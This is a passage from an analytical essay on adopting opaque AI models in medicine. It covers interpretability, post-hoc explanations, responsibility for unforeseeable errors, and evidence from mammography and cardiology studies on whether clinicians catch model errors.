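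Aspirin is also a less reassuring example than it looks. Doctors gave it to feverish children for decades before researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness of the brain and liver. Children with viral infections were a failure region that took most of a century to find. Aspirin did a great deal of good in the meantime, which is an argument for tolerating some ignorance, but its history also shows how long a failure region can stay hidden when nobody is looking for it.

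### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, denies that opaque models are necessarily more accurate, and thinks people usually don't have to choose between accuracy and understanding. As Grote explains, she wants developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Interpretable models, such as short decision trees, have built-in constraints that let a person follow how the inputs lead to the output.

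Adams describes a case where being able to read the model would have helped. Developers trained a model to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the training data because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients most in need of treatment. Anyone who saw "asthma lowers risk" written down would have spotted the problem. In an opaque model it could have stayed hidden, perhaps along with other rules just as bad.

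London argues instead that the model was right about who died under the care that hospitals normally gave, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. This seems correct, but it may be a lot to expect of the tester, who has to realise that "who will die?" and "who would die without treatment?" are different questions. Seeing the model's rule about asthma is a very good way to realise this.

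The philosopher Joshua Hatherley and colleagues have objected that accuracy alone doesn't help patients, since a doctor has to act on the output. Suppose doctors alone are right about 70 of 100 difficult cases, an opaque model is right about 90, and an interpretable one about 85. If the doctors distrust the opaque model and follow it only half the time, regardless of whether it's right, they will be right about 80 cases. If they follow the interpretable model 80% of the time, they will be right about 82, even though that model is less accurate.

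These numbers depend entirely on how doctors behave, and different behavior could easily reverse the result. Grote cites research in which people struggled to notice glitches even in quite simple interpretable models because they had too much information to process. People can also read a model without knowing where it errs. The formula for the nurse's points score, for example, didn't show which patients it was wrong about.

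There may also be no interpretable model to switch to. Babic and colleagues favour such models where developers can build them, but say this is difficult for images and text. Grote is more hopeful about mixed designs, and discusses a neural network for mammograms that copies how radiologists compare a scan with past cases. If a hospital can get an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the opaque one, it should probably use the interpretable model. Otherwise it has to choose between an opaque model and no model, and London's argument applies.

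### Explaining a model after the fact

Many developers hope to keep the opaque model and add an explanation. A *post-hoc explanation* is a simpler account of how the model's outputs relate to its inputs, produced by a second method. One well-known method, LIME, fits a linear model that approximates the opaque model around one case. Babic and colleagues use the example of Steve, whose loan application a model has rejected. LIME might show that Steve would have got the loan with a somewhat higher income.

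But a straight line can follow a curve closely at one point and not everywhere. Suppose a model's risk score is the square of some measurement. The score rises by about 2 points per unit near a measurement of 1, and by about 6 near 3. Two patients with those measurements would hear different things about how much the measurement matters, and neither would learn how the model works overall.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes a stronger conclusion from Rudin. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. So a simpler explanation has to be wrong somewhere. It may still be useful, as a road map is despite its inaccuracies. But a simplified explanation would probably leave out the odd patterns that cause strange errors.

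Babic and colleagues object that these explanations also give people the wrong kind of reason. A *motivating* reason is what moved someone to act, and a *normative* reason counts in favour of the action. If a patient asks why a model put them low in the queue for a kidney, LIME can't reliably identify what led to the ranking, and it doesn't show that the ranking was fair either. The hospital should instead defend the way it shares out benefits and harms. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it, a view closer to London's than to Rudin's.

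Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations on the grounds that they help users. Human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and we still find those reasons useful. In one experiment they cite, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the model's output came with a heat map of the areas that influenced it than when they saw the output alone. With the heat map, they were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

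The evidence on the other side is also substantial, and Hatherley and colleagues report much of it themselves. Researchers have produced reassuring explanations for untrained networks. Other studies found that explanations did not reduce, and sometimes increased, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Grote adds that a heat map shows a doctor where to look but not what to look for there.

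A heat map that poorly reflects the model's reasoning could still help a radiologist by drawing their attention to part of the scan they had skipped. Hatherley and colleagues are right that Rudin's argument doesn't make explanations useless. But a hospital that wants this benefit has to test whether its own staff get it, and shouldn't treat a sensible-looking explanation as evidence that the answer is correct. In an emergency, the hospital may do better without an explanation. Wabro, Herrmann and Winkler (2024), in *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?*, argue that a well-designed opaque model could then be ethically preferable to a worse explainable one.

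### From a test score to the next patient

If a doctor is right 95% of the time, we know roughly what the other 5% looks like, because we make similar mistakes ourselves. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that this background knowledge lets us judge from a doctor's track record how far to believe them. We have no such knowledge about a model, so its score is a less complete guide to how far to believe it. They still think a better score counts in a model's favour, other things being equal.

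Strange errors can make a test score seem less informative than it is. Suppose 1% of scans contain a faint flaw that no human can see, and the model is always wrong about those scans and always right about the rest. Its tested accuracy is 99%. That is still the right figure to use for the next patient at the same clinic, on the same scanner, because nobody can tell whether the new scan has the flaw, and the average already includes scans that do.

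Now suppose the clinic buys a new scanner that puts the flaw in 20% of its images. The model's accuracy drops to 80%, and the staff see nothing unusual. If the model had been bad at scans of women with implants, staff at a clinic with many such patients might have expected more errors. But an invisible trigger can become twenty times as common without giving anyone a reason to test the model again.

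Tested accuracy is therefore decent evidence of how a model will perform on patients who resemble those in the test and are scanned on similar equipment, and a fair way to compare two models under those conditions. It is much weaker evidence of performance at a new site or in a later year, which is usually the situation of a hospital buying a model. The hospital can partly fix this by testing the model on its own recent cases and repeating the test whenever it changes a scanner or starts serving different patients.

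Local testing still gives only an average, which leaves out how much harm each error does. Grote also argues that a model with good overall results may not be reliable in a particular case, just as a drug's average effect doesn't determine the best treatment for one patient. The rare blood disorder in the oncologist example mattered for the same reason.

### What would have to be true of the human

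Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who thinks a tumour may be malignant. An AI with a better record reports with high confidence that it is benign. The radiologist has disagreed with the AI several times before and been wrong, so they defer to it and don't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Without the AI, the radiologist would have kept to their correct judgement.

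This radiologist had the final say, was competent, and even noticed the problem. The premise that a human will stop the model's errors clearly needs more than that. For a given error, it needs all of the following:

- The human examines the case itself, with enough time and information to form a view.
- They can get this case right without the model. Being good on average is not enough if they tend to fail on the same cases as the model.
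- They have some reason to doubt the model's answer in particular.
- They are willing to act on the doubt, and the hospital lets them.

Even a human who meets these conditions could do more harm than good by overruling the model when it is right. Suppose the model is wrong about 10 of 1,000 scans. A radiologist corrects 6 of those, but also wrongly overrules the model on 1% of the other 990 scans, which is about 10. The final tally is about 14 errors, compared with 10 if the radiologist had simply copied the model. If all errors are equally bad, the radiologist improves on the model only when

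*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

where *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the radiologist corrects, and *w* is the share of its right answers that they wrongly overrule. Here *e* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.6, so *w* has to be below about 0.6%. The more accurate the model is, the more selective the human has to be.

A better record strengthens the argument for using the model early, but it also gives radiologists more reason to defer when they disagree with the model. A radiologist who always defers will never stop an error. To be a safeguard, the radiologist needs evidence about the particular case strong enough to outweigh the model's record, and a policy for disagreements that lets them act on that evidence.

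Radical errors are much easier to catch in some tasks than in others. They are easiest to catch when the answer is visibly absurd, as when a model calls a cube a hippopotamus. "No cancer" never looks absurd by itself, so the radiologist has to search the scan to find the error. Grote separates models that work as a doctor's peer, such as a second reader of mammograms, from those that far outperform doctors, such as one that predicts kidney failure from health records. A doctor can check a peer by doing the same task, but there is little anyone can do to check a prediction of kidney failure two days ahead except wait. Human review may therefore be weakest for the models that offer the most benefit.

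Opacity might affect how closely people check a model's recommendations, but it isn't obvious whether they would check more or less. Véliz and colleagues wonder whether being able to retrace a recommendation would protect doctors from complacency, and say it is an open empirical question whether opaque models cause more complacency.

### Who answers for an error nobody could foresee

Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that a strange error can do harm for which nobody is culpable. On most philosophical accounts, a culpable person must have been aware of the likely consequences of their actions and of their moral significance. The engineers who built the model couldn't have predicted a strange error, because its trigger looks irrelevant and the wrong answer is nothing like what a human would say. Ignorance doesn't excuse someone who neglected to learn what they could have learned. But Rathkopf and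 Heinrichs think that, without a general theory of how strange errors arise, nobody could have found out.

They limit this conclusion in two ways. First, many of a model's errors aren't strange, and developers who don't look for the ordinary ones, or who ignore what they find, are culpable for the results. Second, people who know that strange errors happen have to account for them, even if they can't predict what the errors will be. Hospitals may have to tell patients about the risk before asking for consent. If developers or hospitals hide it, they are culpable for harm that patients could not have foreseen.

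The claim that nobody could have known about these failures seems weaker than the rest of the argument. A letter in the corner of an X-ray seems irrelevant to any doctor, but researchers now know that models pick up on such marks and can test for some of them. A developer who released a chest X-ray model today without checking for these shortcuts could hardly claim that nobody knew about them. As testing improves, fewer errors will count as unforeseeable.

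Because some harm will still be no one's fault, Rathkopf and Heinrichs want schemes that compensate patients without first identifying a guilty party, alongside efforts to find and hold responsible anyone who did act badly. Funding such a scheme requires a rough estimate of how often the model does harm, but not of which cases it gets wrong. If errors seriously harm 4 patients in every 100,000 scans, and each receives £250,000, a charge of £10 per scan would cover the payments. Someone would still have to establish that the model contributed to the harm, which could be difficult when a missed tumour is discovered years later. The fund would also need large reserves, because hospitals using the same model share its errors and their claims might arrive together.

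Others think that professionals can be responsible without understanding the model. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors use MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain, and that we still hold them responsible for mistakes made with the scanners. This shows that doctors can be responsible for how they use a machine without understanding it, but it is weaker support for holding them responsible for errors that even the manufacturer couldn't predict.

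Lang and colleagues have a better reply. They agree that nobody is to blame for an unforeseeable error, but they say the company and the hospital chose the ignorance behind it. The company knew it was selling a model whose mistakes nobody could anticipate, and the hospital knew it was buying one. Both may have been right to go ahead, since refusing the model would have left patients exposed to human error. But they accepted the risk knowingly, so they should divide the responsibility for it. Under Lang and colleagues' proposal, developers would be responsible for predicting and correcting errors, and hospitals and doctors for explaining the model's advice to patients and making amends after harm. In the radiologist's case, that might mean an apology that doesn't use the AI as an excuse, and help from the hospital with the family's costs.

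This reply works because it shifts the focus from the error to the decision to use the model. Someone who couldn't have foreseen a particular error could still have expected the model to make some. Véliz and colleagues remark that how aspirin works is a fact of nature, whereas how a model works depends on us, which supports the same conclusion.

The weak point in Lang and colleagues' argument is that it treats taking responsibility as voluntary. They say that a hospital that refuses to take responsibility does wrong but isn't blameworthy, which would be hard to explain to a bereaved family. The law may not help much either, since the recent review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* describes legal responsibility for AI-related harm as not fully settled. A hospital could avoid relying on goodwill by agreeing with the developer, before the system is used on any patient, on who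 will investigate errors and who will pay.

### Which premises need evidence

Only the premise that people may use what they don't understand depends mainly on argument, and the argument is fairly strong. The objections to it concern whether a readable model would do better, or how much testing is enough to show that a tool works. London's examples don't answer either question for a particular model, but they show that opacity alone is not a good enough reason to refuse one.

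A hospital would need results from its own patients and staff to judge whether a model's test score will hold there next year and whether its radiologists will catch the errors that testing missed. It would need the same kind of evidence to estimate the harm of waiting, which depends on how much better the staff would do with the model. Philosophical argument cannot settle these questions. People can make the premise about answerability true by agreeing to it in advance, but until they do, a hospital has no right to assume it.

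## When adding a model improves decisions

A model that only gives advice changes a decision only when someone switches from their own answer to the model's. A switch can correct a mistake or create one, so whether a hospital gains overall depends on how often each happens.

### The condition for benefit

Adding a model changes a doctor's accuracy by

*a* × *s* − *b* × *t*

*a* is the share of cases where the model is right and the doctor wrong, and *s* is how often the doctor then switches to the right answer. *b* is the share where the model is wrong and the doctor right, and *t* is how often the doctor then switches to the wrong answer. The model helps if *a* × *s* is larger than *b* × *t*.

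Take a doctor who is right about 80% of cases and a model that is right about 90%. If their errors are independent, we would expect this in 1,000 cases:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 720 | 180 |
| Model wrong | 80 | 20 |

Switching to the model's answer would correct the doctor's error in 180 cases and introduce an error in 80. A doctor who switches in half of all disagreements will correct 90 errors and make 40 new ones, so their accuracy rises from 80% to 85%.

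This doctor cannot tell when the model is right, and benefits only because the model is right more often. In general, *a* − *b* equals the model's accuracy minus the doctor's, because the cases that both get right cancel out. So if *s* and *t* are equal, the doctor ends up between their own accuracy and the model's. To beat both, the doctor has to switch more often when the model is right than when it is wrong. For example, a doctor who switched in 90% of the 180 cases and 50% of the 80 would be right about 922 cases, compared with the model's 900.

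Error consistency matters only for a selective doctor like this one. If the model's 100 errors all fell on cases the doctor also got wrong, switching to the model's answers could correct 100 of the doctor's errors and introduce none. Switching half the time would still add 50 correct answers, as before. But the selective doctor would get only 890 cases right instead of 922, because they could no longer catch any of the model's errors.

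The formula assumes that the doctor's own answer would be the same with or without the model. That is reasonable if the doctor writes it down before seeing the model's output. A doctor who sees the model's marks while reading might search less carefully, which could lower the 80%.

### Losses in a failure region

Suppose the same doctor and model meet 1,000 cases from a failure region, where the model is right only half the time. The model is right and the doctor wrong in 100 cases, and the doctor is right and the model wrong in 400. By switching to the model's answer in half of all disagreements, the doctor corrects 50 errors and makes 200 new ones, so their accuracy falls from 80% to 65%.

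If a share *f* of the hospital's cases falls in this region, the average change in percentage points is

5 × (1 − *f*) − 15 × *f* = 5 − 20 × *f*

This is zero when *f* is 0.25, so the hospital breaks even when a quarter of its cases are in the region. At that point the model's overall accuracy is 80%, the same as the doctor's.

The region could be much smaller than that and still matter. If it contains 100 of 1,000 patients, the 900 outside it get 45 more correct decisions and the 100 inside it get 15 fewer. A hospital that measures only the average will see an improvement of three percentage points and may never learn that decisions got worse for a tenth of its patients.

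Medicine often accepts this kind of trade. Screening programmes send some healthy women for biopsies so that other women's cancers can be found early. This can be defended because each healthy woman had some chance of benefiting when she agreed to the scan. The same defence applies if the model fails because of random flaws in the image, since every patient's prospects improve by three points. It doesn't apply if the model fails on women with breast implants, because their prospects are worse at every visit and the benefit to other women does little to compensate them.

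As with the oncologist, the result depends on how much harm each error does. The model prevents three errors outside the region for every one it causes inside, so it does more harm than good if the errors it causes are more than three times as bad as those it prevents. If staff could recognise patients in the region and ignore the model for them, they would keep the 45 extra correct decisions and avoid the 15 extra errors.

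### Rules for combining readers

A hospital can also decide in advance how to combine two answers, instead of leaving it to the doctor. Two simple rules are to flag a scan if either reader flags it, or only if both do. The table gives the expected results for 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, assuming each reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and their errors are independent.

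| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80% | 95% | 80 | 495 |
| Flag if either flags | 96% | 90.25% | 96 | 965 |
| Flag only if both flag | 64% | 99.75% | 64 | 25 |

Under the "either" rule, a cancer is missed only if both readers miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. A healthy woman avoids a false alarm only if both readers clear her, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. The hospital finds 16 more cancers but also raises 470 more false alarms. If the two readers made identical errors, neither rule would change the results.

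Real readers fall in between. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that, in Danish screening data from 2014 to 2018, the first radiologist had a sensitivity of 63.7% and a specificity of 97.8%. Two radiologists, with a further review to settle disagreements, reached 73.9% and 97.9%. If the second radiologist had been as good as the first and made independent errors, flagging every scan that either radiologist flagged would have given about 87% and 96%. The further review kept false alarms down, but it presumably also rejected some real cancers that one radiologist had spotted. Both radiologists probably also missed many of the same tumours, especially any that were too small to see on the scan.

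A model is more useful when its errors differ from a radiologist's. If it overlooks different tumours, it could add much more than an equally accurate second radiologist who overlooks the same faint tumours as the first. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist plus the model detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. The uncertainty range was from no difference to 9% more.

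### What experiments find on average

In most experiments, a person sees the model's answer and then makes the final choice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If doctors' test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a gain of about 5 points.

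People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). This pattern would arise if people couldn't tell when the AI was right, because their accuracy with AI would then fall between their own unaided accuracy and the AI's.

The average combines opposite results, which Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate with an earlier set of experiments. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI that was right 73% of the time. They would have scored the same by switching to the AI's answer in about 78% of disagreements, chosen at random. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with an AI that was also right 73% of the time. Switching at random would have lowered their accuracy towards 73%, so they must have been good at choosing when to follow the AI.

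The wider data fit this contrast. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI's answer. This is plausible, but the pooled results can't confirm it.

Most of those studies used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone) published *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering only generative AI, which produces text or images. They had AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because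 most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each step by hand, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong. But the new result closely matches the old one, though it draws on almost entirely different studies.

Adding a model can improve a person's decisions even if the two together do worse than the better of them would alone. When the person and the model are about equally good, the higher of their measured scores tends to be partly luck, which makes that standard slightly too hard to meet. A hospital considering a model to assist its doctors would otherwise have them decide alone, so it should first compare the doctors' decisions with and without the model. The shortfall matters more if the hospital would consider letting the model decide by itself, but then no human would catch the model's strange errors.

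People may also do badly in these experiments because they get little practice or feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session and never learned which of their answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions that gave participants this feedback.

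When participants got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, they tended to do better than either the AI or people alone (*g* = 0.30), though the uncertainty interval included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. Even if feedback does help, it is hard to get in mammography, because a radiologist may wait two years to learn that a cleared scan contained a cancer.

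Results from medicine are broadly encouraging but uneven. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies. With AI, sensitivity rose from 66% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%, but the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The studies covered different cancers and types of scan, so even a clear average would be weak evidence about one hospital's model.

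### Cardiologists who overruled a model that was right

Severe aortic stenosis is a dangerous narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested software that detects it from ultrasound measurements. Experts selected 200 heart scans, half of them severe cases. Five cardiologists then read every scan once with the software's answer and once without, in two rounds four weeks apart.

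The software flagged all 100 severe cases, 18 of the 50 moderate cases, and none of the 50 cases with mild or no narrowing. On the severe cases, *b* was therefore zero, and following the software could only help a cardiologist. Each of the five cardiologists read all 100 severe cases, making 500 readings in total. They identified the case as severe in 397 readings without the software and 419 with it. Their misses fell from 103 to 81, a reduction of only about a fifth, even though the software was right on every severe case.

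The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random severe case above a random non-severe one. It rose from 0.865 to 0.883 with the software, with a *p*-value of 0.064. If the software made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 6 times in 100, slightly more than the usual limit of 5. By the study's standard, the result did not show that the software improved accuracy, although the cardiologists read about 24% faster with it.

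After seeing the results, the researchers repeated the analysis without one cardiologist. For the other four, the measure rose from 0.866 to 0.894, and the *p*-value fell to 0.005. A reader who saw only this second analysis would think the software clearly worked.

The paper's figures imply that the excluded cardiologist found 86 of 100 severe cases unaided, while the other four found 311 of 400, an average of 78 each. The excluded cardiologist also found 86 with the software. Yet the paper describes this person's unaided sensitivity as low and suggests that they resisted changing their habits. The table of results instead attributes the exclusion to their accuracy getting worse with the software's help.

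Leaving out whoever benefited least will always raise the average, even if the software does nothing and the five cardiologists differ only by luck. The *p*-value of 0.005 doesn't allow for this, because the calculation treats the four as if the researchers had chosen them in advance. A hospital that buys the software also can't leave out the doctors it doesn't help. The second analysis is a reason to run another study with more cardiologists, but it shouldn't replace the first. Echo IQ, which makes the software, sponsored the study, and three of its five authors were company employees or paid consultants.

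The cardiologists may have been less stubborn than the results suggest. The study left out poor-quality scans, which probably made the software's task easier. In an earlier group of US patients, the software detected 82.2% of severe cases. Following the software every time would have worked very well in this study, but a cardiologist might reasonably want more evidence before doing so with ordinary patients.

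### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Radiologists have already adopted one kind of breast-screening software before finding out whether it helped. *Computer-aided detection* (CAD) programs mark suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The FDA approved the first in 1998. Early studies on selected mammograms were promising, and use grew quickly after Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, report that radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008.

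In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, an early experiment, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom later turned out to have interval cancers. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, but they also recalled healthy women for more tests in 24% of readings instead of 17%. The software had marked something on 82% of the healthy women's mammograms. About a quarter of the women in this experiment had cancer, compared with only about one in 200 in ordinary screening, where the same rise in recalls would affect many more healthy women for each extra cancer found.

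In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of CAD in everyday practice, covering 429,345 mammograms from 43 US centres, seven of which had started using CAD between 1998 and 2002. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that with CAD, radiologists recalled 32% more women, and 20% more women had biopsies, with no clear improvement in early detection. The researchers estimated that for every additional cancer CAD helped to find, 156 women were recalled unnecessarily.

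Radiologists would have needed extraordinary judgement to avoid this. For each real cancer that CAD marked, they also had to consider about 2,000 false marks. A radiologist who dismissed 99% of those would still act on 20. Even a very small *t* in the benefit condition could cancel the gain, because radiologists had far more chances to switch to a wrong answer than to a right one.

Lehman and colleagues used 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 to test whether old CAD software and radiologists' inexperience with it could explain the Fenton team's results. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screenings either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

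Centres that bought CAD might still have differed in other ways from those that didn't, so the researchers also looked at 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, but it suggests that CAD may sometimes make radiologists less accurate. They mention an earlier experiment in which radiologists were more likely to overlook a visible tumour if the software had left it unmarked.

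*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a randomised trial of 31,057 women that compared one reader using computer-aided detection (CAD) with two readers. According to *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*, the two approaches performed similarly. CAD may therefore have adequately replaced a second reader in that programme, even though American radiologists reading alone got no measurable benefit from it.

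The poor results did little to stop American clinics from using CAD. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* puts its use at over 92% of US centres that offered digital mammography by 2016, a year after Lehman's study. This is a problem for proposals to start using a model now and reconsider when better evidence arrives, because by the time the evidence on CAD arrived, clinics had bought the software and insurers were paying more than $400 million a year for its use.

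### The Swedish trial

The software that screening programmes use today is much better than CAD was. Developers designed CAD's image features by hand, whereas newer models learn theirs from large collections of mammograms. The strongest evidence that they help comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial in which a model marked suspicious areas and selected which scans needed a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned women to this procedure or to standard reading by two radiologists.

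Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported what happened at screening, and Gommers and colleagues followed with the interval cancers in January 2026:

| | With the model | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
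| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with the model found 76 more cancers than those without it, while recalling only about seven more women who turned out not to have cancer. They also did 44% fewer readings. Computer-aided detection (CAD) had never produced results close to these in American practice.

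Interval cancers are a better test of whether the model's group missed fewer dangerous tumours. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower in the model's group, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target but did not show that the model reduces interval cancers.

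The improvement in sensitivity is less impressive than it first appears. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the group screened with the model and 93 in the other, a difference of only 11. Adding the cancers found at screening gives 420 known cancers in the first group and 355 in the second. Random assignment should have made the true numbers about equal, so most of the extra cancers found with the model did not correspond to interval cancers in the other group.

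Chance may explain part of the gap. A later screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, in which case the model gave those women an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them would raise the measured sensitivity without helping anyone. But 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, so they cannot all be dismissed as harmless. Finding out how much the women benefited will take longer follow-up.

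In MASAI, the model usually replaced the second radiologist, so the trial is good evidence for making that replacement. It doesn't show how much a hospital would gain by adding the model and keeping both radiologists, or whether the benefit came from the model's marks on the scans or from having two radiologists read the riskiest ones.

The Korean AI-STREAM study, in which a single radiologist had the model's support, comes closer to testing a pure addition. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the model and 5.01 without it, and recalls didn't change significantly. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with a model and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women with the model. Neither study randomly assigned women to readings with or without the model.

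*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM into an estimate of 13% more cancers detected, with a range from 17% fewer to 55% more. The review advises against using this figure because the studies addressed different questions. AI-STREAM, the Korean study, is the most relevant to a clinic where one radiologist reads each scan. MASAI provides much stronger evidence for a clinic that hopes to save radiologists' time by dropping most second readings.

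## Whether people notice when the model is wrong

A clinic that drops most second readings leaves one radiologist to catch the model's errors on most scans. The radiologist might notice that the model has become unreliable and stop using it, or might reject a wrong answer about one patient without judging the model overall. In experiments, professionals have rarely noticed that a model was failing. How often they rejected individual wrong answers seems to have depended a lot on what else they knew about the case.

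### A model that got worse during use

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with a model's help. The paper calls them physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Participants read beforehand that the model had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers split the recordings into four blocks of ten and edited the model's answers so that nine were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that the system was malfunctioning.

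Half the participants saw the model's answer before they heard the recording. The other half used *human-first reading*, in which a person records a judgement before seeing the model's output. They could then change their judgement. Their first judgements showed how well people did without the model's help.

With the model, participants judged 81.5% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58.3% in the last. In the second and third blocks, they were more accurate than the model (60% and 50%) but less accurate than the human-first group had been before seeing the model's answers. Unaided accuracy didn't change significantly from block to block, so harder recordings can't explain the decline.

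The model was wrong throughout the last block, so anyone who disagreed with it was right. Yet the human-first group's final accuracy in that block was only 52.1%, below its unaided accuracy. Some members must therefore have given up correct answers after seeing the model's wrong ones.

After the experiment, 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the model had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, the number rose to 18. The other 30 reported no drop in reliability, although the model had just been wrong ten times in a row.

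The participants had no answer key, but they could have noticed that they were disagreeing with the model more often. If a person is right in a share *h* of yes-or-no cases and a model in a share *m*, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in a share

*h* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*) × *m*

Someone who is right 75% of the time would disagree with the model on about 3 recordings in the first block, 4 or 5 in the second, 5 in the third and 7 or 8 in the last. The rise from 3 to 5 could easily be due to chance. Seven or eight disagreements in ten cases should be hard to miss, but the person couldn't tell from the disagreements alone whether they or the model was wrong.

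Many participants seem to have blamed themselves. In the human-first group, participants' confidence in their first judgements fell over the four blocks even though those judgements got no worse. It also fell sooner than their trust in the model did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt their own ears before they doubted the model.

The researchers list several limits. Participants couldn't examine a patient or check vital signs, which would make errors easier to spot in a real clinic. They also had no competing tasks or tired colleagues, which would make errors harder to spot. The model got worse quickly and in the same order for everyone, so the order may have affected the results. The last block combined wrong answers with mismatched pictures, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed. Nearly half the participants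 had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the findings.

### Two tests of oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of whether human oversight has worked. The person and the model together should do better than the model alone, and at least as well as the person alone. In the first block, participants would have scored higher by copying the model. In the later blocks, they beat the model but did worse than people working without it.

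Passing one of these tests is easy. Almost anyone can beat a model that is always wrong, or improve on their own score by sometimes copying a model that is much better than they are. The benefit condition implies that someone who can't tell when the model is right will pass one test and fail the other. Passing both would be evidence that a person can recognise the model's errors, but the participants didn't pass both in any block.

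If a hospital wants a model only as a supplement, the more important test is whether its doctors are at least as accurate with the model as without it. If they are less accurate, patients are worse off because the hospital bought the model. Whether doctors with the model are more accurate than the model alone matters more to a hospital that already relies on the model and wants to know whether paying someone to check it is worthwhile.

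### Right answers that doctors give up

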